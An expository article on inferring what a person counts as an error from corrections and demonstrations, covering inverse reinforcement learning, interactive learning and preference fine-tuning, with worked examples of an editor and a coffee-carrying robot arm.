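# Learning what a person counts as an error: inverse reinforcement learning, interactive machine learning and fine-tuning on comparisons

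## What a correction says and what a learner must recover

A correction is a change that a person makes to what a machine did or was about to do, or a label that marks it as wrong. People routinely make corrections as they use software and robots, and three groups of methods try to learn from these and related signals. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from their behaviour. Interactive machine learning retrains a model while a person corrects it. Fine-tuning on comparisons adjusts a model, now usually a large language model, to fit people's judgements of which output is better. These methods usually aim to produce a system that does a task well or writes answers people like. A narrower aim is to learn what a particular person counts as an error.

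Suppose an editor at a furniture company checks letters to customers that a language model has drafted. In one draft, the model writes that a customer's sofa will arrive on 14 March. The editor strikes out "on 14 March" and sends the rest.

If an editor deletes a delivery date from a letter to a customer, the system has at least four possible explanations. The date may only be wrong, because the lorry comes on the 16th. The editor may not want dates in letters, since customers hold the company to them. She may have found no support for the date in the order record, and would have deleted any other unsupported claim. Or she may like short letters. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a hidden preference drives a user's edits, but describes edits as implicit feedback that is open to diverse interpretations. The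 preference can also change with the occasion. For example, the same person may want an informal tone for family and a formal one for colleagues.

Asking the editor for her rules in advance would help, but probably less than one might hope. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that users may not list all their preferences when they instruct a model, and may not even be aware of them.

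Other letters would help show which explanation is right. If the next draft contained a delivery date that the warehouse had confirmed, an editor who dislikes dates would strike it, but an editor who objects to unsupported claims would leave it. If another draft had no date but promised that the fabric would never fade, only the second of these two editors would strike the promise. A long letter with a source for every sentence would bother only an editor who wants brevity. The system cannot yet tell these editors apart, because it has seen one deletion and none of these letters.

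### Policies, rewards and imperfect choices

In all of these methods, a policy is a rule that gives the action or output a system produces in each situation, or the probability of each possible action or output. For a writing assistant, Misra and colleagues define the policy as a function from a context to a probability distribution over texts. The context can include the user's request, the existing document and data such as a calendar. For a robot arm, the situation is the position and speed of the joints, and the action is the torque the motors apply.

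A reward function assigns a number to states, actions or outputs, and a higher number means more wanted. Writing one by hand is unpleasant work. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to inverse reinforcement learning, uses driving as its example: the designer would have to list every behaviour that matters, then decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. The behaviours on such a list become features, which are measurable properties of a behaviour or output, such as the distance from a laptop or the number of unsupported claims. The simplest reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

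reward = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

For the editor, one might try a weight of −2 for each unsupported claim and −0.1 for every hundred words. These weights are a guess at what would reproduce her choices, and she need not have the numbers in mind.

To connect such a guess to what she actually does, a learner needs some account of how people choose. If people always picked the best option, a single slip would refute every sensible guess about what they want. Most of this research therefore assumes noisily rational choice, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

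P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward)

Dividing each of these quantities by their total over all the options turns them into probabilities. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero the choice is completely random, and as β grows towards infinity the person always picks the best option (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). Papers often call the same assumption Boltzmann rationality.

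Suppose the editor can either leave the unsupported date or strike it. Leaving it has reward −2 and striking it has reward 0, if we ignore the three words saved. With β = 1 the exponentials are 0.135 and 1, so she strikes the date with probability 1 ÷ 1.135, or about 0.88. Under this model, she leaves roughly one such date in eight. With β = 3 the probability of a strike rises to 0.998, and with β = 0 it falls to 0.5.

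A learner runs this calculation in reverse, inferring the reward from the observed choice. For the sofa letter, suppose that "dates are unwelcome" and "unsupported claims are errors" both put the reward for striking 2 points above the reward for leaving. Both then predict the strike with probability 0.88, so observing it doesn't change the odds between them. The guess that she only likes short letters gives the strike a probability of about 0.50, because at −0.1 per hundred words, cutting three words adds almost nothing to the reward. One deletion therefore shifts the odds against that guess by a factor of only about 1.8.

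The result also depends on what else the editor could have done. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a correction, a demonstration or a comparison as a choice from a set of options, which often nobody has written down. A person who switches a robot off could instead have let it carry on. An editor who strikes a date has less obvious alternatives, such as leaving it, softening it to "in about two weeks" or calling the warehouse. If the warehouse does not answer the phone on Fridays, striking a date on a Friday is weaker evidence that the editor objects to dates than striking one on a Tuesday. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a learner may infer the wrong reward if it gets the set of options wrong.

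Even counting the options is difficult, because near-duplicates change the probabilities the formula gives. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes two equally good routes to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. The formula gives each a probability of 0.5. If two more routes are added on the right, nearly identical to the one already there, the left route's probability drops to 0.25, although nothing about it has changed. The formula comes from a theory of choice among distinct options, but possible movements or sentences can differ only slightly from one another. The same problem arises when an editor has one way to keep a date in a sentence and a dozen trivially different ways to reword the sentence without it.

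Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the deeper objection that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways that random noise does not describe. Their examples include framing effects, where the wording of a choice sways the decision, and loss aversion. In a simpler case, suppose the editor leaves one date in eight unchanged, and the warehouse had confirmed each of those dates. A learner with no feature for confirmation would attribute those letters to carelessness, although they are its best evidence of where her rule stops applying.

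### What an error criterion contains

The standard that the editor applied to the sofa letter needs a name. An error criterion is the standard by which a person judges an output wrong, and it has four parts:

- **Property:** what the person looks at, such as whether a claim has support.
- **Limit:** how much of it the person will tolerate, which may be none.
- **Scope:** the cases that the standard covers.
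- **Seriousness:** how bad a breach is.

This is a working definition, not a settled term. Neighbouring research often uses the word *criteria*, but not always with these four parts. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), which presents a tool for checking the outputs of language models, uses it for the requirements that people apply when they grade. People who assess translations have a more formal vocabulary. *MQM Terminology*, a glossary from the web-standards body W3C, defines an error by its type, severity level and root cause. Type and severity correspond roughly to property and seriousness. Root cause is how the mistake came about, which is useful to whoever has to fix the process but is not part of the judge's standard. The working definition also includes limit and scope because a learner who sees only the editor's deletions has to guess both.

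The scope of a correction is easy to underrate. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studies feedback in plain words, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." This instruction plainly covers an email to the boss but not a birthday message to a friend. The hard cases lie just outside the boundary. Under a rule that certain Python programming questions should get code and no explanation, a request for a basic queue class is in scope and a question about the Haitian revolution is not. Stephan and colleagues call a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing "near-scope", because it resembles the cases the rule covers but the answer should not change. The confirmed delivery date in the editor's work is also near-scope, because it looks just like the date she struck but her correction does not cover it.

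An error criterion is different from a goal, a ranking or a policy, though it resembles all three. A goal is what to aim at. The letter should answer the customer's question and leave her willing to buy from the company again, and a warm, clear letter may do that very well even if it gives an invented date, at least until that date, the 14th of March, arrives. A ranking puts outputs in order. The editor prefers a draft with one unsupported claim to a draft with three, but she sends neither. A policy settles what to do. A system that never mentions dates will get past the editor on every question of delivery without having learned her rule, and it will still make unsupported claims about other things, such as that the fabric never fades.

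The distinction has some philosophical support. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should answer to normative standards suited to their role, rather than to people's preferences as such. They object that current practice conflates judgements about a particular norm with all-things-considered preferences. An editor with forty letters left and a train to catch may prefer, all things considered, to send a draft she knows contains an error. If a learner treats her sending it as approval, it misreads her standard, because her choice reflected her lack of time. One can accept this distinction without accepting their whole case against preferences.

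### The editor and the robot

The editor's actual rule is that any unsupported claim is an error. The property is whether the company's records support a claim, the limit is zero, and the scope is every letter to a customer. A breach is serious enough that the letter cannot go out as it stands. She treats length as a matter of taste. She trims wordy drafts when she has time but has never called a letter wrong for being long.

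Her edits reflect both her rule and her taste, and the finished text doesn't show which one prompted a given change. Striking the date, for example, removed an unsupported claim but also shortened the letter. The size of a change is a poor guide too. She enforced her rule by deleting three words, but trimming forty from a greeting may have nothing to do with it. When she changes nothing, which Misra and colleagues call an empty edit, the draft may have met her standard or she may have missed something.

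The other example is physical. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a coffee mug from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. When the arm does the task badly, the person can push it. Bajcsy's lecture on this line of research, *Sources of human feedback*, lists tasks that people had to teach such an arm: keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, don't go over the laptop. In the running example, the arm's planned path takes the cup across the laptop, and the user, who wants the cup kept away from it, pushes the arm aside.

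Many robot controllers treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its old path over the laptop. Losey and colleagues treat the push as evidence that the robot's objective, modelled as a weighted sum of features, is wrong. But a push, like a deletion, doesn't show which of its effects the person intended. A hand that shoves the arm sideways may also tilt the cup, and a learner that treats every change as deliberate will infer that the user wants the cup tilted.

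The user's wish is also less definite than the editor's rule. The property is presumably the distance between cup and laptop, but he has never said how far away the cup should be. He may mean that farther is always better, in which case a weight on distance describes his wish well. Or he may only want the cup to stay at least, say, 20 centimetres away, and not care how much farther it is. A learner that mistakes the second wish for the first will send his coffee on a long detour around the table. We also can't tell from his push whether any of this holds when the cup is empty.

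The three approaches learn from different evidence and produce different things. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) defines inverse reinforcement learning as finding a reward function that explains recorded demonstrations of a person doing the task. Interactive machine learning updates a model after each small round of input from a person, who checks the result against what they wanted before correcting it again. Fine-tuning on comparisons uses people's judgements that one output is better than another to produce a policy that favours the kind of output they chose, often by first training a reward model to score outputs.

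Inverse reinforcement learning returns a reward function, interactive machine learning returns a retrained model, and fine-tuning on comparisons returns a policy. None of the three returns the editor's rule as a property, a limit, a scope and a degree of seriousness, so anyone who wants the rule has to infer it from the output.

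## Inferring goals from demonstrations

Someone who wants a robot arm to keep his cup away from his laptop can show it what he means before it makes any mistake. He guides the arm by hand from the cabinet down to the table a few times, and each guided movement is a demonstration. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, and an algorithm searches for a policy that maximizes it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstrations.

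Most versions follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose the features. For the arm, these might be the length of the path and the number of times the cup passes over the laptop.
2. Collect demonstrations and measure the features in each one.
3. Assume how the person chooses, for example by noisily rational choice.
4. Fit a reward, which usually means finding weights that make the demonstrations look like good or likely choices.
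5. Plan with that reward to get a policy.
6. Compare the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations. If they differ, adjust the weights and plan again.

The designer sets the features and the model of how a person chooses, and the demonstrations can do little to change either. If the user is worried about spills but the learner has no feature for tilt, it will still attribute his movements only to length and the laptop.

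How the learner models the person's choices matters as much. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the noisily rational formula in two ways. In one, the person picks the option with the highest reward but perceives each reward with random error. In the other, the person weighs reward against a penalty for departing from a default way of choosing, and the formula multiplies each option's exponential term by the option's probability under that default. Suppose the user always swings the arm round the left side of the table because he sits there. A learner whose model leaves out this habit may infer that he is avoiding the laptop on the right.

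### Two routes past a laptop

Suppose the arm has only two routes to the table. The short route is 4 units long and passes over the laptop once. The long route is 6 units long and avoids it. Over many demonstrations, the user takes the long route nine times in ten. With β fixed at 1, the rewards are:

short route = 4 × length weight + laptop weight

long route = 6 × length weight

Under noisily rational choice, the odds of the long route against the short one equal the exponential of the difference between their rewards. The observed odds are 9 to 1, so

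2 × length weight − laptop weight = ln 9 ≈ 2.197

This is one equation with two unknowns. A length weight of −0.5 and a laptop weight of −3.197 satisfy it and describe a fairly patient user. A length weight of −1 and a laptop weight of −4.197 also satisfy it, but describe an impatient user who minds distance twice as much and crossing the laptop somewhat more. Both users would take the long route nine times in ten.

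If the laptop is moved so that avoiding it adds 5 units to the path instead of 2, the patient user takes the detour with probability 0.67 and the impatient user with probability 0.31. A robot that picks the likelier route will go around the laptop for the patient user and over it for the impatient one. Dividing each user's laptop weight by their length weight gives the detour at which they would be indifferent between the two routes, 6.4 units for the patient user and 4.2 for the impatient one.

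Odder preferences also fit. A length weight of 1.099 and a laptop weight of zero describe someone who doesn't mind coffee above his keyboard but enjoys long journeys, and who therefore also takes the long route nine times in ten.

A thousand more demonstrations on the same table would not distinguish these people, but a few on a different table might. If the user took the 5-unit detour half the time, that would give a second equation, which would fix the weights at about −0.73 for length and −3.66 for the laptop. This works only if the features and the choice formula are right and someone thinks to move the laptop.

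### Four ways to fit the reward

Research on the problem began by assuming that the demonstrator behaves optimally. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to characterise every reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. They used a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The reward depends on the state. The value of a state, V, is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from that state onward, with later rewards discounted.

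The demonstrated policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action leads on average to more valuable states:

average V after the demonstrated action ≥ average V after any other action

Oh derives this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* from the standard condition for an optimal policy. The reward in the current state is the same whichever action the person takes, so it drops out of the comparison.

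A reward of zero in every state also passes, because every value is then zero and each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. Under that reward, any behavior is optimal. The Indian Institute of Science lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes an exercise on finding an obvious reward that satisfies inequalities of this kind, then introduces a secondary objective to narrow the choice. Ng and Russell's objective maximizes the margin by which the demonstrated action beats the best alternative, summed over all states, minus a penalty on large rewards. This usually rules out the zero reward. But nothing about the user suggests that his preferences have wide margins, so the rule selects a reward without adding evidence for it.

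The assumption that the user acts optimally also fits the two routes badly, because a perfectly rational user who sometimes takes each must value them equally. Choosing the long route nine times in ten would then indicate the same preference as choosing it five times in ten.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to learn good behaviour without determining the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and compute a policy's feature expectations, the average total of each feature under that policy. The policy's expected reward is the weighted sum of these totals, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected reward, whatever the weights are.

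A lecture from McGill (2024) covers the case where the two policies' feature expectations don't match exactly. If the absolute differences between them sum to ε and no weight is larger than 1 in absolute value, the policies' rewards differ by at most ε.

The algorithm looks for the weights under which the demonstrator most outperforms the policies found so far. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until no choice of weights gives the demonstrator much of an advantage. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of features, but doesn't depend on the number of states or on how complicated the demonstrator's policy is. This makes the method practical for large problems if someone has found a short list of features that covers what matters.

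In the two-route case, the user's average path length is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8, and he crosses the laptop 0.1 times per trip. A robot can match both numbers by rolling a ten-sided die and taking the short route on a one. The patient user, the impatient user and the lover of long journeys would all be equally content with it. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, and promise only performance close to the expert's. That is very useful to someone who wants a robot to carry coffee on this table, but it doesn't reveal what the user counts as an error. The robot also can't work out from the matched averages what to do once the laptop has moved.

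Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the candidate rewards and attach a probability to each. The rule is Bayes's:

P(reward | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | reward) × P(reward)

The last term is the prior, which represents the learner's beliefs about the reward before seeing the demonstrations. The term before it comes from modeling each action as noisily rational. The result is a distribution over rewards. In this setting, the learner already knows what each action does to the world.

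Suppose the learner starts with equal belief in the patient and the impatient user. The demonstrations are equally probable under both, so its belief stays at 50:50. It then predicts the 5-unit detour with probability 0.49, which reflects its uncertainty. If the user refuses the detour once, the odds move to about 2 to 1 in favour of impatience. The prior can also make a user who prefers long journeys very unlikely, which is sensible because few people want their coffee carried further than necessary. But the original demonstrations don't help distinguish between these users, because they leave the learner's relative beliefs unchanged among weights that satisfy the equation.

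A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to matching feature expectations and asked which of the many matching distributions over paths to choose. Their answer is the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. When actions have certain outcomes, this leads back to the familiar formula, applied to whole paths:

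P(path) ∝ exp(total reward of the path)

The learner then looks for the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The slope of this objective, which shows how to change each weight, is remarkably simple:

slope for a feature = observed average of the feature − average the current weights predict

In the two-route case, the learner starts with both weights at zero. The model gives each route a probability of 0.5, so it predicts an average length of 5 and an average of 0.5 laptop crossings. The observed averages are 5.8 and 0.1, which are 0.8 higher and 0.4 lower than predicted, so the learner raises the length weight and lowers the laptop weight. It repeats this until the predictions match the observed averages.

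Every step raises the length weight by twice as much as it lowers the laptop weight, and with small steps the climb ends at about 0.88 for length and −0.44 for the laptop. The positive length weight implies that the user likes long routes, yet these weights fit the demonstrations perfectly. Different starting weights would have led to different final weights. A designer can prevent this error by ruling out positive weights on length, but that rule has to come from what the designer already knows about people's preferences.

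Giving probabilities to whole paths also changes the predictions. Suppose three routes have the same reward, and two of them share their first stretch. A model that assigns probability step by step splits it equally at each fork, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. This corrects a bias due to where the forks are, but exposes the model to the near-duplicate problem that Bobu and colleagues described, since every extra copy of a route gets a full share of the probability.

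Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to over 100,000 miles of GPS records from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features of the roads and turns. Slides from the University of Toronto report the average share of a driver's route that each model's predicted route matched. Maximum entropy reached 78.79%, compared with 77.30% for a Bayesian model that chooses action by action, 75.29% for a method based on margins and 72.38% for a baseline that used expected travel time. Learning from drivers clearly improved on the travel-time baseline, while the choice among learning methods mattered less. The figures measure how well each model predicts routes in one city, and several quite different sets of weights might predict those routes about equally well.

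### Demonstrations for language models

The classical methods must replan each time they change the reward, which is already slow for a robot. Nobody can list every possible letter to a customer, so researchers working with language models either use samples or read a reward out of a model they have already trained. Three recent methods take these approaches, and the rewards they return differ mainly in how much a person can learn by looking at them.

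The usual way to train a language model on demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in a set of example answers. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that, under certain assumptions, this is a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The logarithm of a token's probability then equals its reward plus the resulting change in the value function V. Over a whole answer these changes cancel, apart from one term that depends only on the prompt.

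To turn this into a usable reward, Li and colleagues compare the finished model with a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning:

token reward = log(probability in the finished model) − log(probability in the halfway model)

If the later half of training halved the probability of "14" in the sentence about the sofa's delivery, that token would get ln 0.5, or −0.69. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so without the comparison with the earlier probability, every extra token would lower the total, and a model trained on the total would learn to stop early.

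Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 100,000 demonstrations, many of them written by other language models, and then trained each one further on its own token rewards. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting models had win rates of 55% to 67% against models that had only been fine-tuned. Without the halfway comparison, the win rates fell to between 40% and 51%. In an example they chose themselves, they changed a correct calculation of overtime pay so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the wrong digit got a low reward.

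Li and colleagues prove that a policy close to the demonstrator's implies a reward close to the right one if the penalty on rewards is strongly convex. Their proof that fine-tuning is inverse reinforcement learning assumes no such penalty, so it is not obvious that the guarantee covers the reward they extract.

This method describes a demonstrator with a long list of token scores. If someone fine-tuned a model on letters the editor had approved, the model might well give an invented delivery date a low score. But the score wouldn't show whether the mistake was giving a date without evidence or including a date at all.

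A learned reward is easier to interpret when it is built from named features. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) describes each answer by eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, five proportions that record the answer's mix of topics, and its length. The paper's method, PARED, uses these numbers, their squares and their products to fit a simple classifier that tells demonstrations apart from answers by the model being trained. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that it is a demonstration. As training changes the model's answers, PARED refits the classifier on fresh ones.

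GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 main demonstrations, with instructions to write half for adults and half for children. None of the demonstrators were human, despite the paper's title. Wiliński and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on these demonstrations and then trained them further in several ways. An AI judge compared each resulting model with its original version, and the table gives the percentage of wins, excluding ties.

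| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Then the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, here a demonstration paired with an answer from the original Qwen model. Learning from the demonstrations how to combine the features worked better for Qwen than raising the two quality scores, but much worse for Gemma. I would not argue from these two results that the learned reward is better in general.

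The best evidence for named features is a failure that occurred when Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and then froze it. The classifier gave a positive weight to length, and the Qwen model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier usually rated the model's long answers as more expert than the expert's own, but the win rate was only 58.1%. Anyone who looked at the weights could have seen this risk. Refitting the classifier during training kept answers to about 648 tokens.

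PARED recovers the features on which the demonstrator currently differs from the model, which need not be the ones the demonstrator cares about. Once the features, their squares and their products have the same averages for the demonstrator and the model, the best classifier has every weight at zero. The zero reward that troubled Ng and Russell is a sign of success here, because it means the model matches the demonstrator on those averages. If a company's drafts never contained unsupported claims, a classifier trained on the editor's letters would give no weight to such claims, even though they are the one thing she never lets through.

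Some of the difference may reflect which model wrote the answers rather than their goals. In a separate test, the classifier had to distinguish GPT-5.1's demonstrations from answers by another model, GPT-OSS-20B. Given one of each at random, it ranked the demonstration higher about 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.1 wrote both answers, one with the special instructions and one without, this fell to about 68%. Much of what the classifier had learned was therefore probably how to tell the two models apart.

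*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) produces the most readable reward of the three, a Python program that a language model writes from demonstrations. The method scores each program on how well it separates states in the demonstrations from states in negative examples, such as the movements of an untrained agent. It then gives the language model the cases that a program got wrong, and the model rewrites the program. The highest-scoring programs go on to the next round.

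In BabyAI, a set of simple tasks in a grid of rooms, eight demonstrations per task were enough for GRACE to produce reward programs that ranked every demonstrated state above every negative one. When one program had to cover many tasks, agents trained on it succeeded in 92% of trials, compared with 95% for an agent trained on the true reward. An established method that learns its reward as a neural network reached 31%, even with 2,000 demonstrations per task. The demonstrator was again a machine, a program that solves the tasks optimally. GRACE did less well on a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers, and Sapora and colleagues regard such inputs as its main limitation.

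They also used recordings of people operating Android phones, and the reward program for setting a timer shows why a readable result is useful. The program gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab and up to 0.7 more as the right digits appear. It gives 100 when the digits match the request, whether or not the timer is running. This is much closer to an error criterion than a table of weights is, because it has a property, a limit and a fairly clear scope. A person who asked for a timer can also read the program and object to it, since they might consider a timer that never starts to be an error.

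The code searches the request for digits and defaults to one minute if there are none, so if a user asked for a timer of "half an hour", a sixty-second timer would get full marks.

Other mistakes come from the demonstrations. In a BabyAI task that requires the agent to open two doors in a set order, GRACE often wrote a reward that ignored the order. In another, which requires moving two balls to particular rooms, it sometimes rewarded picking the balls up and dropping them anywhere. The demonstrator had opened the doors in the right order every time, but had never shown that the other order was wrong. Sapora and colleagues point out that a suitable negative example easily fixes such errors, though someone first has to know that the order matters. Treating everything the trained agent does as a negative example would require no such knowledge, but it would also mark the agent as wrong when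 it opened the doors correctly.

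## What demonstrations leave undecided about goals and prohibitions

A learner that watches someone at work can misjudge what they want for two reasons. The first is ambiguity, which researchers call a lack of identifiability. Even if the learner correctly models how the person chooses, several rewards may fit the behaviour equally well, however much of it the learner sees. The second is misspecification, which means that the learner's model of how the person chooses is wrong. The learner may then settle with great confidence on a reward that isn't the person's.

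Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse both problems for the three models of choice that most research uses. In these models, the person either always acts optimally, is noisily rational about the long-run value of each action, or maximises reward plus a bonus for random behaviour (maximum causal entropy).

### Different rewards, identical behaviour

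A simplified version of the coffee errand has two states, with the cup either in the cabinet or on the table. In each state, the arm can leave the cup where it is or move it to the other place. The user treats a reward one step later as worth half as much, so his discount factor γ is 0.5. He gets 1 point for every step on which the cup stays on the table, and nothing for anything else. His best policy is to move the cup to the table and leave it there.

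Now give each state any number at all, called its potential Φ, and change the reward for every movement as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(state after) − Φ(state before)

This change is potential shaping. With a potential of 0 for the cabinet and 4 for the table, it gives these rewards:

| Movement | Old reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the cabinet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
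| Cabinet to table | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| Stays on the table | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Table to cabinet | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The new reward describes a man who is pleased when his coffee arrives, is mildly annoyed to see it standing there, and hates having it taken away. He still acts as he would under the old reward. If the cup is in the cabinet, moving it at once is worth 1 point under either reward, and waiting a step is worth 0.5. If the cup is on the table, leaving it there is worth 2 points under the old reward and −2 under the new one, while taking it back is worth 0.5 and −3.5, so leaving it is better by 1.5 points under both.

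The same cancellation occurs over any sequence of movements. The reward for entering a state adds that state's potential, and the reward for the next step subtracts it. Discounting makes the two amounts equal, so only the potential of the starting state remains, and no action can change that.

Noisily rational choice depends only on the differences between the values of actions, so the two men also make the same mistakes at the same rate. With β = 1, each moves the cup out of the cabinet with probability 0.62 and leaves it on the table with probability 0.82.

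Chance adds another ambiguity. Suppose an open mug spills one time in ten when the arm carries it over the laptop. If one user loses 10 points only when the mug spills and another loses 1 point on every crossing, both lose an average of 1 point per crossing, so they also behave identically. Skalse and Abate call this kind of change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states (S′) of an action without changing the average.

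They prove that under noisily rational choice and maximum causal entropy, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when some combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. If the person always acts optimally, many more rewards fit the demonstrations, because the learner sees which action is best but not by how much.

None of this matters much for a robot that keeps doing the same task in the same environment. Under the two noisy models, every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward. Under the optimal model, every reward that fits has the same best policies, but may rank the remaining policies differently. That difference matters for an error criterion, because judging how serious an error is requires comparing bad outcomes, and a person who never makes mistakes gives a learner little evidence about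 which of two bad outcomes is worse.

Problems start when the robot uses the reward under different conditions. Suppose it plans with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5. With the old reward it still brings the coffee. With the new one it leaves the cup in the cabinet forever, because the 2 points for delivery no longer make up for either an endless series of small penalties afterward or a loss of 4 for taking the cup back.

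A change in the physics can be just as bad. If the user puts a lid on the mug and spills fall to one in a hundred crossings, the man who minds spills loses only 0.1 points per crossing, but the man who minds crossings still loses 1. The open-mug demonstrations also fit an odder reward, which gives 100 points for each safe crossing and −910 for each spill, because it too averages −1 per crossing. With the lid on, that reward averages 89.9 points per crossing, so a robot that had learned it would seek out laptops to carry the mug over.

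Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in reverse order. If the effects of actions differ at all between the old environment and the new one, two rewards that both fit the old behaviour can be at a distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to it, in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. Even a small change is enough, because rewards more extreme than 100 and −910 can compensate for its small size.

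These theorems cover every possible reward, including many that nobody has ever held. A designer who lets the reward depend on only a few features, and rules out rewards that favor spills, will face less ambiguity than the theorems describe.

Demonstrations in several environments also help, as Skalse and Abate report that Cao and colleagues showed in 2021. If the learner knows what the detour costs the user, his choices with the open mug reveal that a crossing costs him 1 point on average, and his choices with the lid reveal that it then costs 0.1. That gives two equations for two unknowns:

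0.1 × spill + 0.9 × safe crossing = −1

0.01 × spill + 0.99 × safe crossing = −0.1

The only solution is −10 for a spill and 0 for a safe crossing, so the user minds spills. A second table served the same purpose for the two routes in the previous section.

Varying the discount factor reduces the ambiguity from potential shaping in a similar way. In the cabinet-and-table case, noisily rational choices at two known discount factors, with β also known, would determine all four rewards up to a constant added to all of them. But the discount factor belongs to the user, so a researcher can't set it to, say, 0.9. Ending the session at random is probably the nearest practical substitute. If each step has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, the expected value of the next reward falls by a tenth.

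### When the person does not choose as assumed

A learner with a wrong model of a person looks for the reward that would have made its imagined person behave as the real one did. Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for finding an acceptable reward this way, for models that would identify the reward well enough if they were right. The learner succeeds if the real person, whatever their reward, behaves as the imagined person would with a reward equivalent to their own. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

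Under the looser meaning, the noisily rational model can be somewhat inaccurate and still work, as long as the real person takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. Suppose the model predicts that the editor will strike 88% of unsupported delivery dates, and she really strikes 70%. A learner that needs only her best policy will still identify it correctly. But if she strikes only 40% after six in the evening, a learner that takes the time of day into account will infer that she prefers to keep unsupported dates in the evening.

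With the noisily rational model, the learner can recover the full ranking only if the person follows the formula exactly, though the learner may be wrong about β. The maximum causal entropy model likewise tolerates only a wrong weight on its bonus for randomness. The model of optimal behaviour tolerates no error, even under the looser meaning.

None of the three is robust to a mistake about the discount factor or about what the person's actions do. Skalse and Abate show that any such mistake, however small, rules out a guarantee of getting within 0.5 of the true reward, a distance at which two rewards are nearly unrelated. For example, if a user in a hurry sends his coffee straight over the laptop, a learner that assumes he is patient will conclude that he doesn't care about the laptop. Such mistakes are also likely. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount by the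 same proportion at every step, but a good deal of behavioural research suggests that they discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward is safe against small disturbances in the behaviour. But their proof relies on people who hardly care about anything, for whom one extra trip over the laptop could reverse the inferred preference. They suggest excluding rewards that describe such people. Their results describe the worst case, and they also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of people caused large errors, but better models reduced them.

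An obvious response is to learn how the person chooses from the same behaviour, instead of assuming it. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that this fails, even if the learner prefers simple explanations. Suppose the editor strikes unsupported dates from Monday to Thursday but lets them through on Fridays. At least four explanations predict exactly this:

- She wants unsupported dates removed, and is careless on Fridays.
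- She wants them removed from Monday to Thursday and kept on Fridays, and carries this out perfectly.
- She wants nothing in particular, and acts from a habit with this pattern.
- She wants them kept from Monday to Thursday and removed on Fridays, and does the opposite of what she wants every time.

Watching her for another year would not help, because all four also agree about next year.

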